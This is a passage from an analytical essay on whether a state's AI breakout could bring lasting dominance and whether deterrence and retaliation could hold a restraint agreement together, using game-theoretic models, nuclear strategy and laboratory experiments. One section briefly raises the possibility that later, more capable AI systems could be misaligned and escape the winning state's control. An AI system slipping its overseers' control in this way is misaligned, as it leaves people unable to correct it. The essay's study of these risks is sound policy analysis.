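Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition had weapons perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's and defeated a large army with few losses. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that armed forces without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also suggest that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. This could help dominance last, because the winner could detect resistance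 before it became organised.

For the Gulf War comparison to hold, a four-month lead would have to contain 20 years of ordinary progress, which means research would have to run at 60 times its normal speed. METR measured about twice the normal speed, at which a four-month lead would contain about eight months of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner would answer that research is not yet fully automated. But a 60-fold speedup is far outside anything researchers have measured, and it would have to apply to weapons as well as to AI.

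Forethought, a research organisation, has studied how a country could dominate others without attacking them, by outgrowing them. When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. But AI and robots could do the work of people, and a larger economy could build more of both, so the richer country might also grow faster.

For example, suppose each country's growth rate is 10% of its output, so that a country with an output of 1 initially grows at 10% a year. If A starts at 1 and B at 0.9, A is 11% ahead. A is 22% ahead after five years, and it produces about twice as much as B after nine years and 12 times as much after 9.9. At ten years the formula gives A infinite output, so something would have to slow its growth before then, such as a shortage of land, energy or minerals. Trade and copying would also help B. But a modest economic lead could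 become overwhelming if this kind of growth lasted long enough.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, criticizes racing but thinks AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

### Nuclear retaliation

To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to neutralize that power's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to provide a dependable way to do this. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or intercept the missiles launched in retaliation. It could never fully rehearse the attack, and a small failure could lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

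Destroying all of a rival's warheads requires near-perfect reliability. Suppose B has 200 warheads and A has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average, two survive, and the chance that none survives is only 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, A would need a success rate of about 99.95% for each warhead. A cyberattack on B's command system could disable all of the warheads or none of them, and A might find out which only after starting a war.

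Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless take the threat to nuclear deterrence seriously in *Against racing to AGI*. They think AI could make submarines and missiles easier to locate, and that fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. Militaries might also give AI more influence over decisions and leave themselves less time to correct a mistake. A state that believed, even wrongly, that a rival could disarm it might keep its forces on hair-trigger alert. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer this as a reason not to race, since a leader could make nuclear war more likely without ever becoming safe from retaliation.

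Unless A advanced very quickly, B would also have time to adapt. B could build more missiles, add decoys or put its launchers in new places. These measures are old and crude, but A's defences would have to keep up with them.

B could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons against an invasion or an attempt to disarm it. The threat would be less credible if B made it because A's economy was growing too fast, or because someone had disabled one of B's data centres. A might therefore leave B's arsenal alone and still keep B permanently behind in AI. In the running example, surviving nuclear forces would raise B's payoff from being dominated above 0, but they might not reduce A's payoff enough to make the breakout a mistake.

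### From research to deployed power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Ding and Dafoe, who think AI advances are unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Even if an AI designed a better drone in an afternoon, it would take factories, materials and tests before an army could use the drone, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

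Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish AI's capabilities from its spread through the economy, which depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production methods around it. If AI spreads in a similar way, a state's power will depend less on having the best model than on how well its companies and armed forces use good ones.

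Cunningham and colleagues give another reason a research lead might not bring power. AI could become much better at narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making training more efficient, without improving as much at messier work. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills. A state could therefore have the world's best automated AI researcher and still lack a system that can run a military campaign.

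These arguments apply least to cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A leader could attack another state's data centres or communications as soon as it had the ability, and perhaps gain time to build whatever does require factories. Forethought's work also challenges the comparison with electricity, because AI could direct workers and eventually robots to build factories much faster than managers did a century ago. So slow deployment is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a lead of ten years would be.

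### Theft and copying

A follower can also catch up by taking what the leader has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level could resist the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no fix would take them to level four or five within a few months. Followers can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the view that catching up is easier than moving the frontier forward, because each further advance takes more computing power and data.

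A secret breakout would remove some of these opportunities. If A never released its new model, B couldn't train on the model's answers. B could still steal the weights, but its copy would start to fall behind immediately. If A's research ran at ten times the old speed, a month-old copy would be ten months of ordinary progress out of date. The copy would still give B an automated researcher, so B could then improve as fast as A if it had as many chips, but would fall behind again if it had far fewer.

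Anthropic redacted its explanation of the recent speed-up partly because publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's lead depends at least partly on knowledge that a spy or a departing employee could take to a rival.

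Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance would be decisive. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, AI at level 30 might dominate a state whose best system is at level 15, but not one whose best system is at level 29. The leader would have to stay far ahead while others copied or stole its technology and possibly attacked its facilities.

### Whether the winner would stay in control

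A state that kept control of its AI during a breakout could still lose control afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that later, more capable systems could be misaligned even if the first was not. Even if each system followed instructions, the people giving the instructions might misuse it, or competition within the state might lead them to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that dominance would last forever, but even in the game where dominance can fade, the prospect of a long period of it would tempt almost any government. If the dominant state has a 2% chance of losing its position each year, restraint is the better choice only if δ is above about 0.994. Deterrence would work again only if the state's leaders expected dominance to end much sooner, or feared being destroyed when it did.

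The case for a decisive advantage would be stronger if a state could reliably track submarines that were trying to hide, or if robot factories could double their own capacity within months. It would be weaker if AI kept improving quickly while armed forces still took years to adopt it, or if a follower stole a frontier model and used it to catch up. Some of this evidence could appear before a breakout, but a secret method of disabling nuclear forces would probably stay secret until its owner used it.

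### Retaliation after a partial or temporary advantage

If a breakout leaves B weaker but not powerless, B can still punish A by racing, restricting trade, withholding materials or components for chips, and asking other states to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without a decisive advantage, the winner could not dominate the other states if they acted together, and some might catch up in time.

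Retaliation then works if it makes A's lead worth less than the agreement. Suppose the lead is worth 6 per round to A if nobody resists. If B and its allies can take away 4, A keeps 2, and restraint is better for A when δ is at least about 0.67, as it was for a state that valued dominance at only 2. If they can take away only 3, A keeps 3, the same as under the agreement. It also gains an extra 2 by cheating in the first round, so it breaks out however patient it is. Retaliation is therefore harder against a partial advantage but can still work, and an ally that can add to the punishment may determine whether the agreement holds.

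If a breakout would give A only a temporary advantage, its appeal depends on how long that advantage would last. Suppose A would dominate for a few years, earning 10 a year while B got nothing, and the two would then race as equals. With one-year rounds and δ = 0.95, A keeps the agreement if its dominance would last four years or less. At δ = 0.9, the limit is two years. At δ = 0.8, even one year of dominance makes a breakout worthwhile. So a short period of complete dominance can tempt a government that the prospect of an ordinary race would have deterred.

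B's willingness to punish may also weaken as A's lead grows. Suppose racing against a stronger A is worth 0.5 per round to B, and giving in is worth 0. B prefers to race, so its threat is credible. But if B's racing lowers A's payoff by 2 per round, A could offer B 0.8 to stop and still come out ahead. B would do better to accept, and if A expects this, the threat to race deters A less. B could strengthen the threat by arranging penalties in advance that it couldn't easily cancel, such as automatic trade restrictions that several countries had to agree to lift.

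## Whether uncertainty about decisiveness restores deterrence

No government can be sure that a breakout would bring permanent dominance, and a state whose attempt failed would face a rival that could still retaliate. The threat of retaliation can't deter a state that is certain of success, but this uncertainty might restore deterrence.

### How likely success can be before deterrence fails

Suppose state A breaks out while state B keeps the agreement. A gets T = 5 in the first round. With probability q, A then becomes dominant and gets W = 10 in every later round. Otherwise B races against it and A gets P = 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good for A when

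C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[P + q(W − P)]

With the running payoffs, this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ + 9qδ, or

δ ≥ 2/(4 − 9q)

When q is 0, δ has to be at least 0.5, as in the ordinary repeated game. A 10% chance of dominance raises the minimum to about 0.65, and a 20% chance raises it to about 0.91. Above a certain threshold, no amount of patience is enough:

q* = (C − P)/(W − P) = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

An extremely patient state hardly cares about the first round, so it compares a certain payoff of 3 with a gamble between 10 and 1. The two are worth the same when the chance of winning is 2/9. For less patient states, the gamble becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of winning, about 0.21 at δ = 0.95 and 0.17 at δ = 0.8.

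So a state is deterred only if it thinks a breakout would probably fail, and being unsure is not enough. A government that gives a breakout even odds of success is as uncertain as it could be, but at δ = 0.95 it values the breakout at about 5.5. Even the earlier estimate of a 25% chance of success, from two even chances in a row, is slightly too high for deterrence.

Doubt can still make inspection more useful. If inspectors would catch a breakout in time with probability p, the chance of success falls to (1 − p)q. At δ = 0.95, inspectors have to catch 79% of breakouts if every undetected one would be decisive, but only 58% if half of them would be. Doubt likewise lowers the success rate that sabotage needs, but it also makes a rival less willing to attack.

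### The size of the prize

The value of 10 for dominance is only an illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on it. Restraint is worth 2 more than a contested race, so a very patient state will gamble once its chance of dominance is worth more than 2. If dominance is worth more than 10, a smaller chance is enough.

| Value of dominance (W) | Threshold q* if failure leads to a race worth 1 | Threshold q* if failure is worth −20 |
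|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 77% |
| 20 | 11% | 58% |
| 100 | 2% | 19% |

The last column shows why nuclear deterrence can survive large prizes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a nuclear first strike costs I to launch, succeeds with probability π and brings a loss of D if it fails. It is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

With I = 10 and D = 500, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is more than 520. If the chance is 99%, a prize of about 15 is enough. A failed AI breakout that leads only to a race is much less frightening than a failed nuclear strike. B could threaten something worse than a race, but A might doubt that B would risk a war over an attempt that had already failed.

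A government that valued dominance at 100 would give up a working agreement for a 3% chance of dominance and a 97% chance of a permanent, dangerous race. It is hard to imagine most cabinets approving that gamble, because officials hold office for only a few years and there is a limit to how much better off their country could be. But a leader who believes that AI will settle who controls the rest of history, or who expects dominance to bring personal power, might accept much longer odds.

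A large prize also weakens deterrence less if the agreement itself is valuable. Suppose dominance is worth 20, but the parties share enough of AI's benefits to raise the value of restraint from 3 to 6. The threshold then rises from 11% to 26%.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model, in which cooperation is worth 1 and dominance some multiple of that. If detection is rapid, the first state to defect might have close to an even chance of winning the race that follows. If losing the race is worth 0 and there is no risk of catastrophe, a state then keeps the agreement only when dominance is worth at most twice as much as cooperation. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 80%, the limit falls to 1.25 times.

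Risk aversion also strengthens deterrence. Payoffs in game theory normally already include a player's attitude to risk. But if 1, 3 and 10 are amounts of wealth or power, a government might value each additional unit less than the last. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, the threshold rises from 22% to 34% for a prize of 10, and from 2% to about 8% for a prize of 100.

Often nobody can put a single number on q. Suppose a government's advisers give estimates from 5% to 40%. A cautious government might judge its own breakout by the lowest estimate, which makes that breakout worth only about 1.6 at δ = 0.95. But the same caution would lead it to judge its rival's breakout by the highest. Ambiguity therefore makes attacking look less promising, but it also makes holding back look less safe.

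### Fear that the rival will break out first

So far, A has trusted B to keep the agreement. But A can't see B's estimate of q, so it has to allow for the possibility that B thinks a breakout would work. Suppose there is a probability h, in each round of restraint, that B breaks out successfully and leaves A with 0 forever. Restraint is then worth

3(1 − δ)/[1 − δ(1 − h)]

If h = 0.02 and δ = 0.95, this is about 2.17 instead of 3. The highest q at which A will hold back falls from 0.21 to 0.11.

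| Chance per round of being dominated (h) | Value of restraint to A | Highest q at which A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 1.19 | None |

In the last row, A does better by racing even if it has no chance of becoming dominant, because racing protects it from a surprise. B can make the same calculation, so nervousness on either side raises the other's h.

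Fear can also make patient governments more likely to break the agreement. With h at 0.02, there is only about a 36% chance that restraint lasts 50 rounds without one side dominating the other. A government with δ = 0.99 cares a lot about those distant rounds, so it values restraint at about 1.01. An ordinary defection that can't bring dominance is worth 1.04, so this government defects even when q is 0. The government that tolerates the highest q is only moderately patient, with a δ of about 0.87.

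Uncertainty makes A doubt its own chances, but it also makes restraint more dangerous, because A can't rule out that B is more confident. Evidence that convinced both governments that a breakout would fail would be better, because it would reduce both the temptation to attempt one and the fear that the other side will.

### Why fear can matter even when both sides are well informed

In *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) found that fear can persist even when both states have nearly the same information. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. An attack starts a conflict and ends the game, with payoffs that depend on who attacked first.

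If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as permanent peace is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. How much a group would suffer as the victim doesn't matter, because neither expects an attack. But suppose each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. A group that is close to attacking now has to consider that its rival's estimate might be a little lower. In the equal case, peace is secure only if a group would choose it even when it thought there was a 50% chance that its rival was attacking. The condition becomes

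peace ≥ surprise attack + (simultaneous attack − being surprised)

where each term stands for what that outcome is worth to the group. The difference in brackets is what a group gains by attacking a rival that is already attacking it. It stays in the condition however small the errors become. Better information makes accidental conflict rarer, but being the victim still has to be tolerable for peace to last.

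In the running example with δ = 0.95, this condition lowers the highest tolerable q from 21% to 18%. If the payoff from being dominated is −8 instead of 0, the limit falls to 10%, although a breakout is no more profitable than before. So an agreement may fail because being dominated would be terrible, even if dominating others would not be especially rewarding.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, larger stocks of weapons on both sides always make peace easier when both sides have full information, because they make conflict worse for everyone. When the two sides have slightly different information, new weapons can endanger peace if they harm the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. Extremely destructive weapons are safer because it hardly matters who strikes first if both sides end up ruined. A decisive AI breakout would be closer to the dangerous case, since the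 winner would gain everything and the loser would be helpless.

In their model, inequality can also help prevent attacks. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by attacking first. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. Two equal AI powers might therefore find it harder to trust each other than a leader and a follower would, provided the follower could still do the leader serious harm.

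Outside help for the victim can either encourage an attack or help prevent one. If allies step in after a delay and end the conflict, they also shorten the cheat's punishment, so under full information the prospect of their help makes an attack more tempting. When states fear each other, the same help can preserve peace by making a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim. Backup data centres and secure nuclear forces would have a clearer advantage, because they would protect the victim without shortening the cheat's punishment.

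*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's hostility makes the other more hostile when striking first brings a large advantage and conflict does little damage. Otherwise, hostility tends to make the other side back down. A secret software project might seem much less damaging than a war and promise an enormous advantage, so a threatening statement about AI could easily provoke the breakout it was meant to prevent.

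### When everyone knows the date

A breakout that would probably fail today might succeed in five years with better models and more chips. If both states know when q will pass the threshold, the agreement may fail long before that date.

Suppose both sides know that neither will show restraint from round 10 onwards. Neither can then be punished for racing in round 9, so both race in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start and lose nine rounds of restraint that both wanted.

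Stafford and Trager considered payments to a laggard, which can unravel in the same way. Paying the full amount at once also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

An unknown date is less harmful. Suppose there is a probability a in each round that q passes the threshold before the next, after which both states race. If a breakout can't succeed before then, restraint is worthwhile when

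δ(1 − a) ≥ 0.5

The uncertainty acts like a lower discount factor. A state with δ = 0.95 and a chance per round of reaching the date of a = 20% behaves like one with δ = 0.76, so it still keeps the agreement. It would keep the agreement until a reached about 47%.

The agreement is much more fragile if an early breakout has some chance of success. If q is already 10%, a state with δ = 0.95 holds back only if a is below about 5%, which means the date is more than 20 rounds away on average. The agreement is this fragile because a state that breaks out successfully would keep its dominance even after the agreement would have ended, while retaliation can take away only the restraint that would have remained until then.

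Public forecasts could therefore do harm if they convinced both governments that a decisive breakout would become possible in a particular year. Forecasts that differed by a decade would do less harm. A treaty with a fixed expiry date has a similar weakness. Plan A would restart frontier development in 2040, so a state considering a breakout in 2039 would be deterred only if it expected some valuable cooperation to continue after the restart.

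The two governments might also learn of the date at different times. If B discovered first that a breakout had become likely to work, A would face the sudden domination represented by h rather than an ordinary race.

### The most optimistic party decides

Doubt about success has to deter the party with the highest estimate of q, just as fear of catastrophe has to deter the least fearful party. Suppose the true value of q is 15%, the limit is 21%, and each government's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A single government then has about a 12% chance of overestimating q by enough to break out. The chance that at least one government does so is about 22% with two governments and 46% with five.

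Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any of several parties can act alone, the one that does is likely to be the one that most overestimated the case for acting. Several firms in one country could create the same danger, though their government might restrain them if it knew what they were planning.

A state's optimism may be justified, because it might have discovered a faster way to improve AI and kept it secret. Suppose 90% of states have a 10% chance of carrying out a decisive breakout, while the other 10% have found a shortcut that raises their chance to 80%. The average q is 17%, low enough to deter a state with δ = 0.95 that knows only the average. But the states with a shortcut know they have one, so they break out.

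This could be the source of the fear in the earlier calculation. If a rival has a 2.5% chance each year of finding such a shortcut, and an 80% chance of success once it does, it has a 2% chance each year of becoming dominant. A state that has found nothing still faces that risk, and its doubts about its own breakout don't make its rival less confident.

Research under the agreement could make this problem worse. Each side would keep testing its permitted systems and might learn more about its own chances than its rival could observe. A side's secret estimate of q could start well below the threshold and rise above it without giving the other side any reason to worry.

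### Learning who is ahead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how information affects risk when states race to build a dangerous new technology. They add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. If two states have performance levels (capability minus safety) of k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

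Emery-Xu and colleagues call the number m decisiveness. It measures how reliably a small lead wins the race, not whether the winner's dominance would last. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1, about 73% when m = 10 and over 99% when m = 50.

A state has a strong incentive to cut corners when every small gain in capability matters, but little incentive when luck will largely determine the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They prove this for races in which neither state knows the other's capability, whether or not it knows its own. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher at extreme decisiveness than when luck determines everything.

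States that learn they are far apart may compete less, because the laggard can't realistically catch up, but those that learn they are close may sacrifice safety to gain a tiny advantage. In one example with strong enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. When m is about 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

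This qualifies the warning from Armstrong and colleagues' model that inspectors might make a race more dangerous by revealing each side's progress. Inspectors would increase the danger mainly if the states were close in progress and small leads mattered a great deal. Early in a technology's development, the same information might keep the state that is behind from taking desperate risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the late 1950s as one example. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. With reliable information, it might have seen that it had no gap to close.

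Their account of the atomic bomb shows how risk can rise as uncertainty falls. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942, the British and American governments were much more confident in the bomb, and the United States then greatly increased its spending. It later conducted the first nuclear test although Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater confidence was not the only reason for taking more risks.

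Roussel and colleagues use almost the same formula for their frontrunner and laggard. If both pause, doubling the uncertainty in the earlier example cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning from 73% to 62%. The harm from catastrophe needed to make the laggard pause too then falls from about 2.8 to about 1.2.

Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their model, so the calculation shows what happens when luck can overturn a lead. Doubt that anyone could build superintelligence should discourage racing too, though this formula doesn't measure how much.

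Neither model lets states punish each other later, so neither directly tests whether uncertainty restores retaliation. They do show that restraint may be easier when a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. But Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides agree on m. They suggest that a state that thinks a small lead matters little could still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees. Confident claims that the next few months will decide the race could therefore be dangerous even if few people in government believe them.

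### Not knowing whether the rival has cheated

Doubt about what a breakout would achieve is different from doubt about whether one has begun. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analysed the second kind. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make, whereas many theories of preventive war assume that a rising state gets stronger through economic growth, which it can hardly stop.

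If the investment is visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace lasts. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In this account, a more effective preventive war can make an attack on an innocent state more likely, because the attacker has more to gain from acting on suspicion.

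The earlier figures for sabotage show how this could happen. If B values domination at −8, it attacks when it thinks the chance that A is cheating is above 33%. Suppose B initially puts that chance at 10%, then notices an unexplained rise in electricity use, which would accompany 90% of breakouts but also occurs 15% of the time without a breakout. B's estimate rises to 40%, so it attacks, although in six out of ten such cases A was keeping the agreement.

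If sabotage worked 90% of the time instead of half the time, B would attack once it was about 22% sure. It might then act on a much weaker sign that also appears 30% of the time when nobody is cheating. Three out of four attacks on that evidence would hit an innocent state. Better sabotage helps against a known breakout, but it also puts wrongly suspected states in more danger.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, arguing that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons programmes could have led to a rational war. The political scientist William Spaniel disagreed on the blog Duck of Minerva. He argued that imperfect information can't explain the war if each country is treated as a single rational actor, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the fighting. If he is right, even an offer of better information may not stop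 a government that has other reasons to attack. His objection challenges their interpretation of Iraq more than the general logic of secret arming.

### Which uncertainty to preserve

Uncertainty about a future shift in power can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* challenges the usual assumption that states know when such a shift is coming. Its model predicts less war when states must instead estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Its tests on past power shifts and wars also support the idea that a sudden advantage is less dangerous than earlier theories suggested.

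The earlier example of two states dividing 100 a year shows why. B could expect 40 a year from fighting now, and it attacked because it was certain to get nothing after A grew stronger. Suppose instead that A has only a 50% chance of growing stronger, and that otherwise they will share the 100 equally forever. With δ = 0.8, if A gives B all of this year's 100, peace is also worth 40 a year to B on average, so B no longer gains by attacking. If A's chance of growing stronger is below 50%, A can keep some of this year's 100 and still avoid a war.

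But this helps only if B doubts that A will grow stronger. If B suspects that A has already begun a secret breakout and that B will soon be unable to respond, uncertainty gives B a reason to hurry. Uncertainty is therefore most useful when it is about whether a breakout would succeed, and most dangerous when it is about whether a rival is attempting one.

A state can preserve the kind of uncertainty that helps deterrence by protecting its ability to respond and keeping some of the details secret. A rival might know how many submarines the state has but not how to find them, or be unable to tell whether a cyberattack would disable the state's backup data centres. The rival could not settle these questions by researching its own AI, so even if it had found a shortcut, it would have some reason to doubt that its breakout would be decisive.

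Inspectors should reduce the dangerous kind of uncertainty by showing each state that the other isn't training a forbidden model. Ideally, they would do this without revealing how to defeat the other state's defences or exactly how close it is to a breakthrough.

Even with ideal inspection of this kind, restraint would still depend on a low q. With the payoffs in the running example, two patient states that trusted each other could keep the agreement if both thought a breakout had a 15% chance of success. If better AI raised that chance to 30%, they would need a more valuable agreement, a worse penalty for failure or a reliable way to stop a breakout before it succeeded.

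## How people and states have behaved when one move could be decisive

Researchers can use a model to calculate what a government would gain from a breakout, but not to tell whether real people would act on that gain. People may be too cautious to gamble on dominance, or frightened enough to attack even when they have nothing to gain. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play small versions of these games. The evidence on governments comes from history, and only a few cases are similar enough to be useful.

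### Cooperation when the victim can retaliate

In laboratory experiments, a computer decides at random after each round whether a game continues, so a 75% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played single-round and repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

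The threat of retaliation made players more likely to cooperate. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round if retaliation could in theory sustain cooperation, compared with 14% if it couldn't. About half the players still defected in games where both sides could have done better by cooperating.

Doubt about the other player helps explain this. In the running example with δ = 0.8, grim trigger has a higher expected payoff than constant defection if a player thinks the other is at least 14% likely to be using grim trigger too. With δ = 0.55, the threshold rises to 69%, although cooperation is still an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only in games where cooperating was the better choice even for players with serious doubts about their partner. An agreement between states that only just met the theoretical conditions would therefore be unlikely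 to hold.

The chance of another round also had a larger effect on cooperation once players had practice. For one set of payoffs, the pooled data imply that raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Governments have experience with other arms agreements, but this situation would be new to them.

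### When the winner eliminates the loser

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports the experiment closest to a decisive breakout. It tested the theory, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas helped develop, that people who care more about the future will fight more if winning has lasting effects.

In one experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, competed in pairs for 100 points a round. Each player had to spend 30 points on the equivalent of arms. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 a round. If either chose conflict, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner netted 40 in the first round, because conflict destroyed some of the points, and the loser lost 30. In every later round, the winner took all 100 points, with no rival to arm against, and the loser got nothing.

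| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from conflict | Choices of conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future made conflict much more common, as the theory predicts. Pedro Dal Bó had earlier used the same three probabilities of another round in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in his experiment was about four times as common with a 75% chance of another round as in a single-round game. His players could punish a defector in later rounds, while the loser of a conflict in the newer experiment could take no further action.

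The two experiments differ in other ways, so the contrast isn't entirely due to elimination. McBride and Skaperdas let each player choose only once per game, and a settlement then lasted until the game ended. Players couldn't agree to disarm, cheat on a settlement or retaliate against a cheat. The experiment shows that many people will gamble on a permanent victory when the odds favour it, but not how long they would keep an agreement if they faced the same temptation every round.

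Players also responded less to the expected gain from conflict than the theory assumes. When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, that gain rose from 15 points to 75, but the share of players choosing conflict barely changed. About a third still preferred to split, perhaps because they disliked risk or unequal results. Others may not have understood the game. Afterwards, 52 players could explain why a longer game made conflict more attractive, and 35 of them had chosen conflict more often at both higher probabilities than in the one-round game. Only four of the other 20 players had done so.

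This caution rarely led to peace, because either player could start a conflict alone. When there was a 75% chance of another round, players chose to split 34% of the time, but only 8% of pairs settled.

A later experimental paper, *The Costs of Conflict*, objects that the damage from conflict should depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. Its model predicts more cooperation when damage depends on arming. That might apply to two nuclear powers preparing for war, but less to a secret AI project, which could gain a decisive lead without destroying anything.

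### Striking out of fear

Some players attack even when they gain no money by it, only safety from a future attack. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. A deactivated player loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can never strike back.

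Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no sign that people attacked out of pure nastiness, but a strong fear that others would. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led up to 80% of players to strike in some conditions. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

Psychologists in Japan found a similar reaction in a pre-emptive strike game. A substantial share of players attacked opponents who could harm them but had no good reason to do so. Players divided into arbitrary groups attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders.

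Abbink and colleagues added an arms race to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend a dollar on a "rocket". A strike cost 1.50 dollars and disabled whichever player had fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. Someone who cared only about money would never buy a rocket or launch a strike.

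When one player started with half a rocket more than the other, so that the two could never be equal, strikes became far more common. When neither could see how many rockets the other had, strikes became much rarer, but players didn't spend significantly less on rockets. Letting players earn money by bargaining with each other also made peace more likely.

The result on hidden rockets supports the idea that a state can deter a breakout by keeping some of its defences secret. But each player in this game knew the other could be arming, so the result doesn't show that secrecy would help under an agreement that forbids arming.

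A successful AI breakout would bring a reward as well as safety, so the temptation to move first should be stronger than in these games. But an AI developer can't disable a rival at the press of a button, and a breakout may take long enough for rivals to reassure each other.

### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play companies racing for technological supremacy. They analysed data from 338 players recruited online. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

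The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had used Unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions.

A small advantage could therefore decide the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once while the other always chooses Safe, that player wins by half a step with a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 units.

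After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They also found, in one of their models, that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This suggests that players copied each other's risk-taking, perhaps to retaliate or to avoid falling behind. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

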